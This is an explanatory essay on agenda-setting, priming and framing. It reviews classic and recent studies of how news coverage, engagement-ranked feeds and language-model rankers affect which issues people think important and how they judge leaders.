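# How language models that rank feeds and answer questions shape which issues people think important

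## What does it mean to set the public agenda?

The public agenda is the set of issues that people in a country think most important at a given time. When an issue gets more coverage, people come to think it more important, an effect called agenda-setting. Researchers first studied this effect in newspapers and television, where editors chose the stories. Software now does much of that choosing in social media feeds, news apps and chatbots. Some of these programs are language models, like those behind ChatGPT. Choosing and ordering items that other people have made is called curation, whether an editor or a program does it.

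In 1963, before the effect had a name, the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, treats that line as the starting point of the field but qualifies Cohen's distinction, because hundreds of studies published since the mid-1980s have found that coverage also influenced people's attitudes.

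### Scarce attention, and the power to ration it

There is far more to read than people have time for. In a 1971 essay, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints at length, the economist Herbert Simon compared the problem to keeping rabbits. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so when information is abundant, attention is scarce and something has to ration it. Simon also pointed out that the reader bears most of the cost of information, and suggested that friends include the hours they spent reading the *New York Times* when working out what it cost them.

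A small fraction of online posts gets a very large share of all likes, shares and comments. In *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found reports of this pattern across platforms and types of content.

Whoever rations public attention can exercise power without persuading anyone. Suppose a city council plans to close a fire station, and the residents who would have objected never hear about it. The station closes without a fight, though nobody has lied to the residents or changed their minds. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that colleagues who looked for power only by checking who won open disputes would miss cases like this. In a passage quoted by the online course provider FutureLearn, they ascribe power to any person or group that "consciously or unconsciously" puts up barriers to the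 public airing of policy conflicts. By this definition, developers whose ranking software keeps the story from residents have power even if they never thought about fire stations.

### A week of crime news

One example can distinguish four terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose the amount of crime in a city stays the same from week to week, and a local news app shows each resident fifty accurate stories a week. In a week of light crime coverage, three of those stories are about crime, all far down the page. In a week of heavy coverage, fifteen are about crime, with several at the top.

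**Salience** means prominence, either in the app or in residents' minds. Crime is more salient in the app in the heavy week, which anyone can verify by counting stories and noting their positions. To learn whether it also becomes more salient in residents' minds, someone has to ask them.

**Agenda-setting** is the link between the two. If the heavy week of coverage leads more residents to call crime one of the city's biggest problems, the app has set part of their agenda. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who named the effect after studying voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought that readers infer how much an issue matters from the amount of information in a story and the story's position. Some definitions claim only a correlation, while others claim a cause. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe a strong correlation between how much the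 media emphasize an issue and how important audiences think it is, whereas Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, say that more coverage leads people to see an issue as more important. The causal claim is more interesting but harder to prove, because a real crime wave would increase both coverage and worry.

The usual explanation of the effect is based on memory. When people are asked what matters, they tend to name what comes to mind easily, which includes issues they have recently spent time on. According to Scheufele and Tewksbury, this explanation attributes the effect to the time and attention an issue has received, rather than to the information in the stories. After a week of heavy crime coverage, a resident who wants longer sentences and a resident who wants fewer people in prison can both name crime without having changed their opinions about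 it.

**Priming** is the tendency of people to give a prominent issue more weight when they judge a leader, party or policy. If the same residents rate the mayor after the light week of crime coverage, they may think of buses and rents. After the heavy week, crime counts for more in their rating, even if the stories never mention the mayor. This helps a mayor with a good record on crime and hurts one with a bad record.

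**Framing** is how a story presents an issue, as distinct from how many stories cover it. The same fifteen crime stories could be rewritten to present a burglary as a failure of policing or as a result of closing the youth clubs. Readers may accept the connection and carry it into their views on what the city should do. Scheufele and Tewksbury would object that these two versions probably contain different facts, so they differ in content, and calling this "framing" stretches the word to cover any persuasion. A purer case is Weiss's pair of headlines for a single election result, "Smith beats Jones" and "Jones loses to Smith".

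McCombs came to regard framing as a second level of agenda-setting, in which coverage makes some aspects of an issue more salient than others. Many researchers disagree, and the distinction is useful for feeds because a program that only reorders posts can make crime more salient without changing how any post frames it. If the program favors some posts about crime over others, though, it also changes which frames people see. Scheufele and Tewksbury speculate that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably requires the reader to pay attention. If they are right, a person who scrolls past ten crime headlines without opening any could still come to think crime is more important.

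### Three agendas

"The agenda" can mean at least three lists of issues. Communication scholars Everett Rogers and James Dearing, whose scheme Weiss summarizes, distinguished the media agenda (issues that coverage makes prominent), the public agenda (issues people think important) and the policy agenda (issues governments act on). In the example, the fifteen stories put crime on the media agenda, the residents' worry puts it on the public agenda, and the council's vote to spend more on police puts it on the policy agenda.

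Influence does not run only from the first list to the third. A big earthquake goes onto all three at once. Audiences also shape coverage, because editors watch what sells, which is why Rogers and Dearing preferred the term agenda *building*. Social media feeds adjust to users' behaviour in real time, as Di Marco and colleagues describe, and do so separately for each user, so there may be no single media agenda.

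Each link between the lists needs its own evidence. A finding that a ranking program favours crime stories is evidence about the media agenda. It does not show whether anyone's view of what matters has changed, let alone whether a government has acted in response.

### Asking people what matters

The standard measure of the public agenda is the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s. Interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", write down whatever people say and sort the answers into categories. More than 450 American surveys included the question between 1950 and about 2010, according to *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011).

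In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the country's most important problem, 13% named inflation, 10% immigration and 1% crime, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of monthly results. The full table adds up to 133% because people may name more than one problem. Most name only one or two, so crime can fall in the table either because people have stopped worrying about it or because they name a war instead. Gallup put a version of the question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025, and politics came first in only nine, including the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

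The question is good at registering quick changes in what is on people's minds. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February 2026, after federal immigration agents killed two US citizens. The attention that followed probably contributed to the increase, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. Mentions rose from 19% to 32% among Republicans and from 5% to 18% among Democrats, but for opposite reasons. Republicans typically talked about illegal immigration and border security, and Democrats about the conduct of the enforcement agencies. The percentage therefore measures how salient immigration is, not how much support there is for stricter immigration policy. A poll like this also can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the killings themselves.

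The answers also depend heavily on the question's wording. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four versions of the question and counted the first problem each person named.

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, country, today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem, world, today | 32% | 7% |
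| Most important problem, world, in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious problem, world, in the future, if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later gave much the same result for the first and last versions. An issue that very few people mention when asked the standard question can be the most common answer to a slightly different one, among the same public in the same month.

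A person asked to name the most important problem may also leave out schools, even if they care about schools more than anything else, because the schools are fine. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) used British data to compared this question with one about the most important *issue*. They found that the answers were strikingly similar and mostly tracked how bad things currently were, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

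Results also differ when surveys name the issues themselves. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as American voters' top priorities in October 2026. Only 3% of adults had named healthcare unprompted the month before, a gap that the difference between voters and all adults can hardly explain. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, gives people a fixed list of issues and asks separately which issues they face personally, as GESIS's *Most Important Issues* documents. The answers can differ because someone who has never been burgled may still think crime is the country's worst problem.

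The most-important-problem question is still useful for studying agenda-setting, because agenda-setting affects which issues come to mind, and an open question measures that. Its answers are a poor guide to what people value most.

### How a feed works

A feed is the list of items that an app shows when a person opens it. Most apps build it in four steps, though the order varies and some steps repeat. The system first collects candidates, perhaps a thousand recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It then scores each candidate, sorts them by score, and filters out some posts, such as those that the user has already seen or that break the platform's rules. A chronological feed skips the scoring and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

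Each step can change how prominent an issue is in the feed. A crime story that is never selected as a candidate cannot appear there, however high it would have scored.

In engagement ranking the score is a prediction of what the user will do: click, like, reply, share or keep watching. A program trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of each action, and the system adds the probabilities up after multiplying each by a weight that the company has chosen. The main feed of X, formerly Twitter, works broadly like this. With two actions the formula is

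score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose a post about the school budget has a 9% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and a post about a burglary has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the budget post scores 0.10 and ranks just above the burglary post, which scores 0.09. If the company decides that a reply is worth ten likes, the burglary post ranks first, with 0.45 to the budget post's 0.19. Nobody told the system to favor crime, but the burglary post rose because people argue about burglaries and the company gave replies more weight.

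Posts that draw reactions become more visible, which can bring them more reactions. Di Marco and colleagues say only that such a loop may emerge and that it may favour emotional and divisive posts. They are cautious because outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of ranking from those of user behaviour.

### When the chooser is a language model

A language model is a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training enables it to answer questions and carry out requests. An app's operator could give the model forty posts and an instruction in ordinary prose, such as "Put first the posts that would most help a resident vote in next month's council election", and the model would return the posts in a new order. This is language-model ranking, in which the model follows written instructions to judge the content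 of posts and order them. It is often also re-ranking, because another system has already picked the forty posts.

The instruction in this example names no issue, but the model will still rank some issues above others. It might put the school budget first because the council sets it, or the burglary first if it has learned from its training text that local elections are about crime. The operator can change the order by rewording the instruction, without retraining the model or collecting new data on users, but cannot easily predict how the new wording will affect the ranking of the fifteen crime stories.

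When a resident asks a chatbot what is happening in the city this week, it lists four or five issues, usually in its own words, so the same system that chooses the issues also frames them.

An editor picks stories by professional judgement, and an engagement ranker picks them by predicting what users will do. What changes when a language model picks them instead, based on a written instruction and what it learned in training about which issues matter?

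## Does heavier coverage make people think an issue matters more?

A program that fills a feed with crime stories can shape the public agenda only if people judge what matters partly by what they see. Coverage of an issue and public concern about it tend to rise together, but to show that coverage causes the concern, researchers had to control the coverage themselves.

### What a correlation can show

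In the fall of 1968, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who were undecided about the presidential election. They asked what each voter was most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also counted campaign stories in the newspapers, news magazines and television broadcasts that reached the town, and sorted both the stories and the answers into five issues, including foreign policy, civil rights, and law and order. The issues that got the most coverage were the ones voters named most often. The correlation between coverage and voters' concerns was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

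The figure compares totals for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the voters who followed the news most closely were the ones whose concerns matched the coverage. It also doesn't show whether the coverage caused the concern. Editors may have covered law and order because their readers already worried about it, or the riots and the war of 1968 may have both filled the front pages and alarmed the voters.

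Many researchers copied the design, with mixed results. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) reviewed that work in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* and concluded that Cohen's phrase "stunningly successful" went well beyond the evidence. They thought that studies of a single moment were a poor test of a process that happens over time, and that studies following issues for years had done better. One of these compared coverage in news magazines with answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question through the 1960s and found a correlation of 0.78.

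A 2019 meta-analysis by Yunjuan Luo and colleagues pooled studies from 1972 to 2015 and found an average correlation of about 0.49 between coverage and public concern, half the Chapel Hill figure. Statistically, differences in coverage account for roughly a quarter of the differences in concern. But averaging correlations does not show whether coverage influences concern or concern influences coverage.

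### Changing the news on purpose

Iyengar and colleagues established the direction of causation with an experiment using videotaped news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to two offices at Yale University on six consecutive days. Participants rated the importance of several national problems on the first day. On each of the next four days, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. They rated the problems again a day after the last broadcast.

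The researchers had in fact edited the tapes, cutting some stories from the middle of each newscast and splicing in others, all real reports from a television archive. In the first experiment, one group saw repeated stories about weaknesses in American defense, and a control group saw none. In the second, each of three groups saw a run of stories on a different problem and nothing on the other two. The researchers told participants the study was about how the public evaluates news programs, and asked them not to watch network news at home that week. No participant voiced suspicion afterwards.

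| Problem emphasized | Viewers | Total time in the news | Rank among eight problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense (November 1980) | 13 | 18 minutes | 6th to 2nd |
| Defense (February 1981) | 15 | 17 minutes | 6th to 4th |
| Pollution (February 1981) | 14 | 15 minutes | 5th to 2nd |
| Inflation (February 1981) | 15 | 21 minutes | no significant effect |

Viewers also scored each problem on four questions, for a total between 4 and 20. After the first experiment, the defense group scored defense about 1.7 points higher than the control group, after adjusting for their starting scores. In the second, the gap was about 2 points for pollution and a little over 1 for defense. Inflation's score had almost no room to rise, because it averaged 18.5 before participants saw any newscasts.

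These are large shifts for less than half an hour of television, but the two experiments had only 28 and 44 participants. The researchers also assigned versions of the news to whole viewing sessions of five to ten people rather than to individuals. People who watch and chat together can influence one another, which makes the evidence weaker still. Iyengar and colleagues did report strong support from two further experiments, which also looked at priming.

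The researchers expected viewers who remembered more about the stories to change their ratings more, but found no sign of this. The more objections viewers raised to the stories, the less their sense of the problem's importance grew (a correlation of −0.40). One participant, for example, dismissed a report on toxic waste as overdone because the reporter admitted to having no evidence of a link with lung disease. Viewers who knew more about politics raised more objections.

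### Publishing by coin toss

The Yale experiment took place in an office rather than a living room, and participants there could not tell their friends about defense on social media. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, tested the effect outside the laboratory. They spent years winning journalists' trust, and 33 mostly small outlets took part in the main experiments, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *High Country News*.

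For each experiment, between two and five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news in that area, such as a presidential speech on immigration. Once the articles were ready, they tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in, and then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

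On average, the outlets published about three more articles in the chosen week than in the other. Posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 additional posts. King and colleagues call this a 62.7% increase, but they compare the whole week's extra posts with the volume of one average day. Relative to the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%. The number of people posting also rose, by 3,287 on the first day, so a few enthusiasts posting more often cannot explain the result.

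The estimate is very uncertain. King and colleagues stopped adding experiments once the effect passed the usual test of statistical significance. This saved money, but it left a plausible range from near zero to about twice the estimate, and stopping at that point also tends to produce high estimates. The articles produced only about 570 extra posts on their own specific subjects. The researchers infer that most participants wrote about the wider policy area, some of them in reply to other posts. That is plausible, but it means that most of the measured effect was only indirectly related to the articles.

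Posting about an issue is also different from thinking it important. Someone may post about water policy because a friend did, and still name inflation when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. The study is strong evidence that a few small outlets can change what people talk about, but weaker evidence about which issues people name as important in surveys.

The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by about 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took, though King and colleagues point out that this need not mean any individual changed their mind. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports later experiments on individual readers, with between 3,251 and 4,296 participants each. Working with the German news site Focus Online, the researchers showed people true or false versions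 of stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The version people read had a large effect on their factual beliefs and approximately none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. The researchers did not ask which issues people thought important, but the results fit the first part of Cohen's remark, that the press often fails to tell people what to think.

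### Taking a hint from the headlines

A resident who opens a news app, sees crime at the top and closes the app has learned only that somebody put crime there. If they conclude from this that crime must be a serious problem, they have followed an **agenda cue**, a sign that the people or systems choosing the news give an issue a lot of attention.

A person following a cue treats the choice of stories as a judgement about importance and adopts that judgement, whereas in the memory explanation people name whatever comes to mind first. Pingree and Stoycheff (2013), in *Differentiating cueing from reasoning in agenda-setting effects*, separated following a cue from reading a story and finding its reasons convincing. They gave people made-up summaries of recent coverage instead of news, listing the share of stories devoted to each issue (Bryanov, 2020, *Delegating Importance Judgements to the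 Press*). This let them vary the cue and the reasons separately.

Cues given without reasons had more influence on people with high "gatekeeping trust", the belief that journalists choose stories by how much the problems matter to society. People without that belief responded more when the cue came with reasons. Gatekeeping trust is narrower than general trust in the media, because someone can think a newspaper is accurate and still doubt that its front page ranks problems by importance.

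*Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (Stoycheff, Pingree and colleagues, 2018) then compared cues about news coverage with cues about what Twitter users were discussing. The news cues worked for five of six issues and the Twitter cues for four. On average, the effects of the news cues were about 78% as large as those in the classic television experiments, and the researchers suggest that cueing may be the main cause of agenda-setting. The comparison is too weak to support that, because the television experiments tested different people on different issues decades earlier. But if the researchers are even partly right, seeing a list of headlines can have much of the same effect as seeing the stories.

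### Top stories and most viewed

Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, tested this effect with screenshots that looked like a real feed. The final sample was 785 people in the United States, recruited online, who each saw three screenshots of Google News with eight headlines apiece. For some people, six of the 24 headlines were about abortion and none were about drugs. For the rest, six were about drugs and none were about abortion. Participants could not open the stories. When they were asked afterwards to list the most important problems facing the nation, 10.8% named the issue they had seen and 4.6% named the one left out.

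The effect varied with the label at the top of the page. Some people saw "top stories", which suggests that news organizations and Google's software chose the stories. Others saw "most viewed", or "recommended" with a note that the portal's users had recommended the stories as important. Bryanov scored each issue from 0, if a person didn't mention it, to 1, if they listed it first. The emphasized issue scored 0.072 higher than the omitted one under "top stories", and about 0.027 higher under the two user labels. Bryanov concedes that people may have been trusting Google rather than the news organizations, and the results fit either explanation.

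The same people also saw a technology page that always included headlines about both cybersecurity and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Only the order changed, with one issue in the top four places and the other in the bottom four. Just under 32% of people named the issue at the top and just over 31% named the one at the bottom, a difference well within chance. The order had some effect under the "top stories" label, but not across the three labels together. People still rated cybersecurity as more important when the headlines about regulating AI were on top.

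Re-ranking changes the order of issues but not the selection. This result suggests that moving an issue up a short list affects its perceived importance much less than adding or removing it does. Bryanov thinks readers may not have taken the order as a sign of priority, since the real Google News page did not rank headlines by importance. The result also may not apply to long feeds. Every participant had all eight headlines in front of them, but most people stop scrolling through a long feed at some point, so ranking an issue far enough down can have the same effect as leaving it out.

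A longer experiment did find an effect of order. In *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience*, Santia, Pingree and colleagues (2022) ran an online news portal for 12 days. They randomly varied how many real, current stories participants saw on three topics. For two other topics, they changed the ranking of stories in a sidebar labelled as showing what was trending or what users recommended. Both changes affected which issues people thought important, regardless of which party they supported. The choice of user label may matter little. A portal experiment in Bryanov's dissertation, *Agenda Cueing in Aggregated Newsfeeds* (2020), found no difference between two such labels, although the design did not fully control what people saw.

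Santia and colleagues found that when the sidebar emphasized racism against Black Americans, participants, especially Republicans, came to rate immigration as more important. The researchers connect this with group threat theory, which holds that people react against other groups when they feel their own group's position is in danger. A curating system that promotes one issue may therefore make people think a different issue matters more, without showing any extra stories about it. This makes it harder to predict an issue's effect from the amount of coverage it gets.

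### Who is most easily moved

People who have experienced a problem depend less on the news to learn about it. Shoppers know that prices have risen before any broadcast mentions inflation, but hardly anyone can check the readiness of the National Guard, the subject of one story in the New Haven experiments. The lack of an effect for inflation fits this pattern, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that inflation was already near the top of the scale.

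The effect also depends on what McCombs and Stroud (2014), in *Psychology of Agenda-Setting Effects*, call need for orientation, which is high when a subject seems relevant to a person who feels unsure about it. Somebody who has just moved to a city and wants to vote in the council election has a high need for orientation and is likely to rely on the news app's choice of issues. A long-time resident who goes to every council meeting has less need for the app's selection.

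The evidence on trust is weaker than the theory suggests. In Bryanov's first test, the effect was greatest (0.114) among people with high gatekeeping trust who saw the "top stories" label. But that interaction was only narrowly significant, and only on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. Stoycheff and colleagues reproduced the role of trust only inconsistently. Neither found that trusting other users' judgement made people more responsive to those users' cues.

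The effect also varies between countries. Researchers who compared 16 nations on five continents linked its strength to people's age, education and political ideology, and to their country's economic development and media freedom (University of Kansas, *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country*, 2018). Most of the experiments described here took place in the United States, so their effect sizes may not apply to other countries.

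### Events, audiences and fragmented media

The experiments separate the effect of coverage from that of real events, such as a crime wave, which could increase both coverage and concern. Everyone in a New Haven experiment lived through the same week of events, and only the tapes they watched differed. King and colleagues could not control events, but they chose the week of publication by coin flip, so surprise events were as likely to fall in one week as in the other.

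The experiments do not show how much of the correlation between coverage and concern comes from coverage. King and colleagues also deliberately chose quiet weeks, so their figure may be wrong for busy ones. They found that discussion of water quality jumped by more than 300% in a day after a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. But the story's timing was not chosen at random, so some of that jump could have had other causes.

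The second objection is reverse causation, in which audiences drive coverage. King and colleagues cite work suggesting that this, together with errors in measuring what people read and watch, can make an estimated media effect wrong by more than 600%. Random assignment addresses this objection too, because participants in Santia and colleagues' portal could not have caused the coverage they were randomly assigned. Outside an experiment, audiences and news organizations can still influence each other. Zhang (2021) argues that the internet has made this more likely, because the public now has its own agenda on social media that news organizations can follow.

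When a feed ranks stories by engagement, users' existing concerns affect the coverage they see. If a man who worries about crime clicks on crime stories, the system shows him more of them. Researchers would therefore find a close match between users' feeds and their worries even if the feed had never changed anyone's mind about what matters. This makes surveys of feed users weaker evidence of cause than surveys of newspaper readers were in 1968, so researchers have to rely more on experiments with live feeds, including those on X.

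More outlets need not mean more variety, and this weakens the third objection to agenda-setting. The objection is that most people once watched the same few news programs, but with thousands of sources they might now each follow their own interests and share no agenda. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, analyzed American online media from 2015 and found that outlets emphasized much the same issues and took them from one another. Partisan websites often led, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were more likely to follow them than to lead them. King and colleagues found effects of similar size among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions.

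This reply works better for publishers than for feeds. Even if a hundred outlets cover immigration heavily, a ranking program can show those stories to one user and hide them from the next. The experiments give good reason to expect that what each user sees will influence them, at least briefly. Iyengar and colleagues measured an effect that lasted a day, and argued that daily news would keep renewing it. Whether separately ranked feeds still produce one public agenda depends on how alike they are, which we can't determine from the 2015 data on publishers.

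## Does attention to an issue change how people judge leaders?

When an issue is prominent, people may give it more weight in judging a leader. This effect, called priming, would give whoever chooses the topics some influence over elections. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often it happens.

### A rating as a weighted sum

Suppose a resident rates the mayor out of 10 on crime, buses and rents. Her overall rating is an average of the three, in which some issues count for more than others:

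overall rating = (weight of crime × rating on crime) + (weight of buses × rating on buses) + (weight of rents × rating on rents)

The weights add up to 1. In this invented example, a week of heavy crime coverage changes the weights and nothing else.

| | Rating | Weight after light crime coverage | Weight after heavy crime coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Buses | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
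| Rents | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Overall rating** | | **5.8** | **4.4** |

If the resident approves of any mayor who scores above 5, she has gone from approving to disapproving. The score fell by 1.4, which is the weight that crime gained (0.4) times the gap between the mayor's rating on crime and the average rating on the other two issues (3.5 points). A mayor rated 6 on all three issues would lose nothing, however much coverage crime received.

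Researchers have to estimate these weights indirectly, by checking how closely people's views on one issue match their overall ratings of a leader. If the match is closer among people who saw more coverage of the issue, researchers infer that the issue has gained weight. Most of the dispute about priming is over that inference.

### Carter after a week of edited news

The New Haven experiments with edited newscasts also tested priming. Participants rated how well President Jimmy Carter had handled each of eight problems and how well he had done overall. Iyengar and colleagues then correlated the problem ratings with the overall ratings, controlling for party loyalty.

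| Problem emphasized | Correlation among viewers who saw the stories | Correlation among other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense (November 1980) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defense (February 1981) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution (February 1981) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation (February 1981) | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction. The inflation stories had not made viewers think inflation more important, yet it still seemed to count for more in their view of Carter. But each group that saw the stories had only 13 to 15 members. On a rough calculation from those numbers, chance could easily have produced every gap except the one between 0.88 and 0.53. The results for Carter's competence were also erratic. In the first experiment, ratings of his competence matched ratings on defense *less* closely among people who had seen the defense stories. Participants were also judging a president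 who had already lost the 1980 election.

In further experiments, Iyengar and Kinder found more support for priming, and the effect was stronger when the stories portrayed the president as responsible for the problem. *Priming Effects in Complex Information Environments*, a study of the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91, found that the volume of coverage alone did not explain daily priming effects, which also depended on whether the coverage made people's existing knowledge seem relevant to judging the president. So five stories about a mayor's police budget may affect the mayor's rating more than fifteen stories about burglaries.

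Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017), in *Media Priming Effect*, repeated one of the later American experiments, published in 1984, with Japanese undergraduates. They used news about relocating US military bases in Okinawa and asked about Japan's prime minister. They registered their plan in advance and found no statistically significant evidence of priming. Theirs is the only replication of the 1984 study listed in FORRT's *The evening news and presidential evaluations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that priming may depend heavily on the population or the media environment. The original experiments may also have overestimated the effect.

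### Before and after Iran-Contra

On November 25, 1986, President Ronald Reagan's attorney general acknowledged that the administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and was using the profits to help fund the Contras, anti-communist rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan's job approval fell from 63% in late October to 47% in early December, according to Gallup's *Reaction to Iran-Contra 30 Years Ago* (2016).

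The fall could have happened without priming. People had learned something new about Reagan, and 79% disapproved of it, so their ratings of his foreign policy probably fell as well. To demonstrate priming, researchers had to show that foreign policy also counted for more in people's overall judgment of him.

Jon Krosnick and Donald Kinder looked for this effect in the 1986 National Election Study, a survey that was under way when the Iran-Contra news broke. In 1990 they reported that opinions about US intervention in Central America were more closely tied to ratings of Reagan among people interviewed after the disclosure than among those interviewed before it. The difference was larger among people who knew little about politics.

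The coverage was real and people saw it at home, which makes the study more realistic than the Yale experiments. But it compared different people before and after the news, so it could not show how any one person's views changed. Opinions about Central America may have come to influence ratings of Reagan, or people may have changed those opinions to fit what they already thought of him.

### Following the leader

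Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that the second explanation is usually right. He reanalyzed four apparent cases of priming using repeated interviews with the same people, and found little evidence of priming in any of them. Instead, some people learned from coverage of an issue where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them then adopted the position of the side they already preferred.

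Suppose a mayor wants longer prison sentences, but few residents know it. At first, her supporters and opponents are equally likely to agree with her. Then heavy coverage of sentencing makes her position known, and many of her supporters adopt it. In a later survey, people who want longer sentences will tend to approve of the mayor. The same pattern would appear if residents had started to give sentencing more weight when judging her, but in this case her approval has not changed.

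Researchers can distinguish the two with a panel survey, which records what people thought before the coverage. If the coverage primed sentencing, residents who already wanted longer sentences should approve of the mayor more, and those who wanted shorter ones should approve of her less. If residents are instead adopting her position, their earlier approval of her will predict how their opinions on sentencing change, and their earlier opinions on sentencing will not predict their approval of her any better than before.

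Lenz extended the argument in a 2012 book, *Follow the Leader?*, using repeated interviews from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University of California, Berkeley, summary of the book, reports that fewer than half of the voters in these surveys could correctly identify the parties' policies in two interviews. This limits how many of them could have based their votes on policy differences.

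If Lenz is right, a feed that promotes sentencing stories affects the mayor's approval less than the theory of priming implies, and affects opinions about sentencing more. It would also widen the disagreement about sentencing between her supporters and opponents.

### Which attitudes can coverage prime?

Lenz's objection applies to opinions about policy. He accepts that voters reward leaders they think have performed well, for example by boosting economic growth. The New Haven participants rated Carter's performance on defense rather than saying whether they wanted a bigger defense budget.

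Performance ratings have a similar problem, though, because people who already dislike a president may rate him lower on defense once it is in the news. Researchers call this projection. In *Priming Under Fire*, Hart and Middleton (2014) tested priming against projection in a survey experiment and found that approval of the president on an issue influenced overall approval, and not the reverse. This is compatible with Lenz's results, since a resident may copy the mayor's position on sentencing and still judge her by whether the streets feel safe.

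Matthews (2017) challenged Lenz more directly in *Issue Priming Revisited*, pointing out that Lenz's analyses largely left out people who, in at least one interview, did not report voting or intending to vote for a major party. These people are the most likely to be undecided, and so to have no preferred candidate to follow. When Matthews included them, using data from six national elections, he found clear evidence that campaigns primed policy issues.

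The effect may also depend on how settled people's attitudes are. In *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, Tesler (2015) argued that new information tends to prime attitudes that are already firm, whereas attention to a subject on which people have only weak preferences tends to change those preferences. On this account, a week of stories about religion in schools would make religious belief count for more in how people judge a leader, while a week of stories about pension rules would mostly teach people their own side's position on them.

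### Does an important issue count for more?

Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, found surprisingly little sign that people who think an issue important give it more weight when they vote. They used American election surveys from 1980 to 2008 to test, in 48 cases, whether a candidate's closeness to a voter's own position mattered more to people who called the issue personally important. It mattered more to them by a statistically significant margin in only eight cases, when chance alone would produce two or three. In 12 cases, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

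Leeper and Robison showed 743 Americans five pairs of invented presidential candidates, with randomly assigned positions on five issues, and asked them to choose one candidate from each pair. Participants had rated the importance of each issue about a week earlier. For immigration, carbon trading and a Pacific trade deal, the candidates' positions mattered about equally to people who cared a lot and people who cared little. Positions on taxing the rich seemed to matter more to people who cared about the issue, and positions on sending troops against the Islamic State seemed to matter less, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had also told some participants that the trade deal was unlikely to affect them. These participants rated the deal as less important, but the candidates' positions on it affected their choices just as much.

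A feed could therefore make people think an issue is more important without changing how they vote. The study is weaker evidence against priming than it first seems, because it looked at candidates' positions rather than their performance. Also, if priming works through what comes to mind first, it may not have to depend on what people say is important to them.

### Issue ownership

A party "owns" an issue if voters think it handles that issue better than its rivals do. Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* (1996) argued that candidates therefore try to win by talking about the issues their party owns, rather than by changing voters' minds about issues it doesn't own.

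Suppose Party A gets 60% of the vote among people most concerned about crime and 40% among people most concerned about healthcare. If each group makes up half the voters, Party A gets 50% overall. If coverage then moves a tenth of all voters from healthcare to crime, and they vote like the others concerned about crime, Party A gets 52%. The gain is the share of voters who moved (10%) times the difference in support (20 percentage points). Every story behind that shift could be accurate and fair to both parties, so checking each one for slant would reveal no problem.

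Petrocik compared news reports, the problems voters named and their votes in American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates emphasized different problems, and the problems people worried about helped predict their votes even after he controlled for the usual predictors. As with other surveys, though, the causation could run both ways, because people who like a candidate may come to worry about whatever that candidate talks about.

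Stubager and Slothuus found that voters' views of which party owns an issue tend to depend mostly on their partisanship, but also on how they think the parties have performed and which social groups they think each party represents. When attention moves from one issue to another, voters who trust the same party on everything will not switch parties, but those who trust one party on crime and another on healthcare might.

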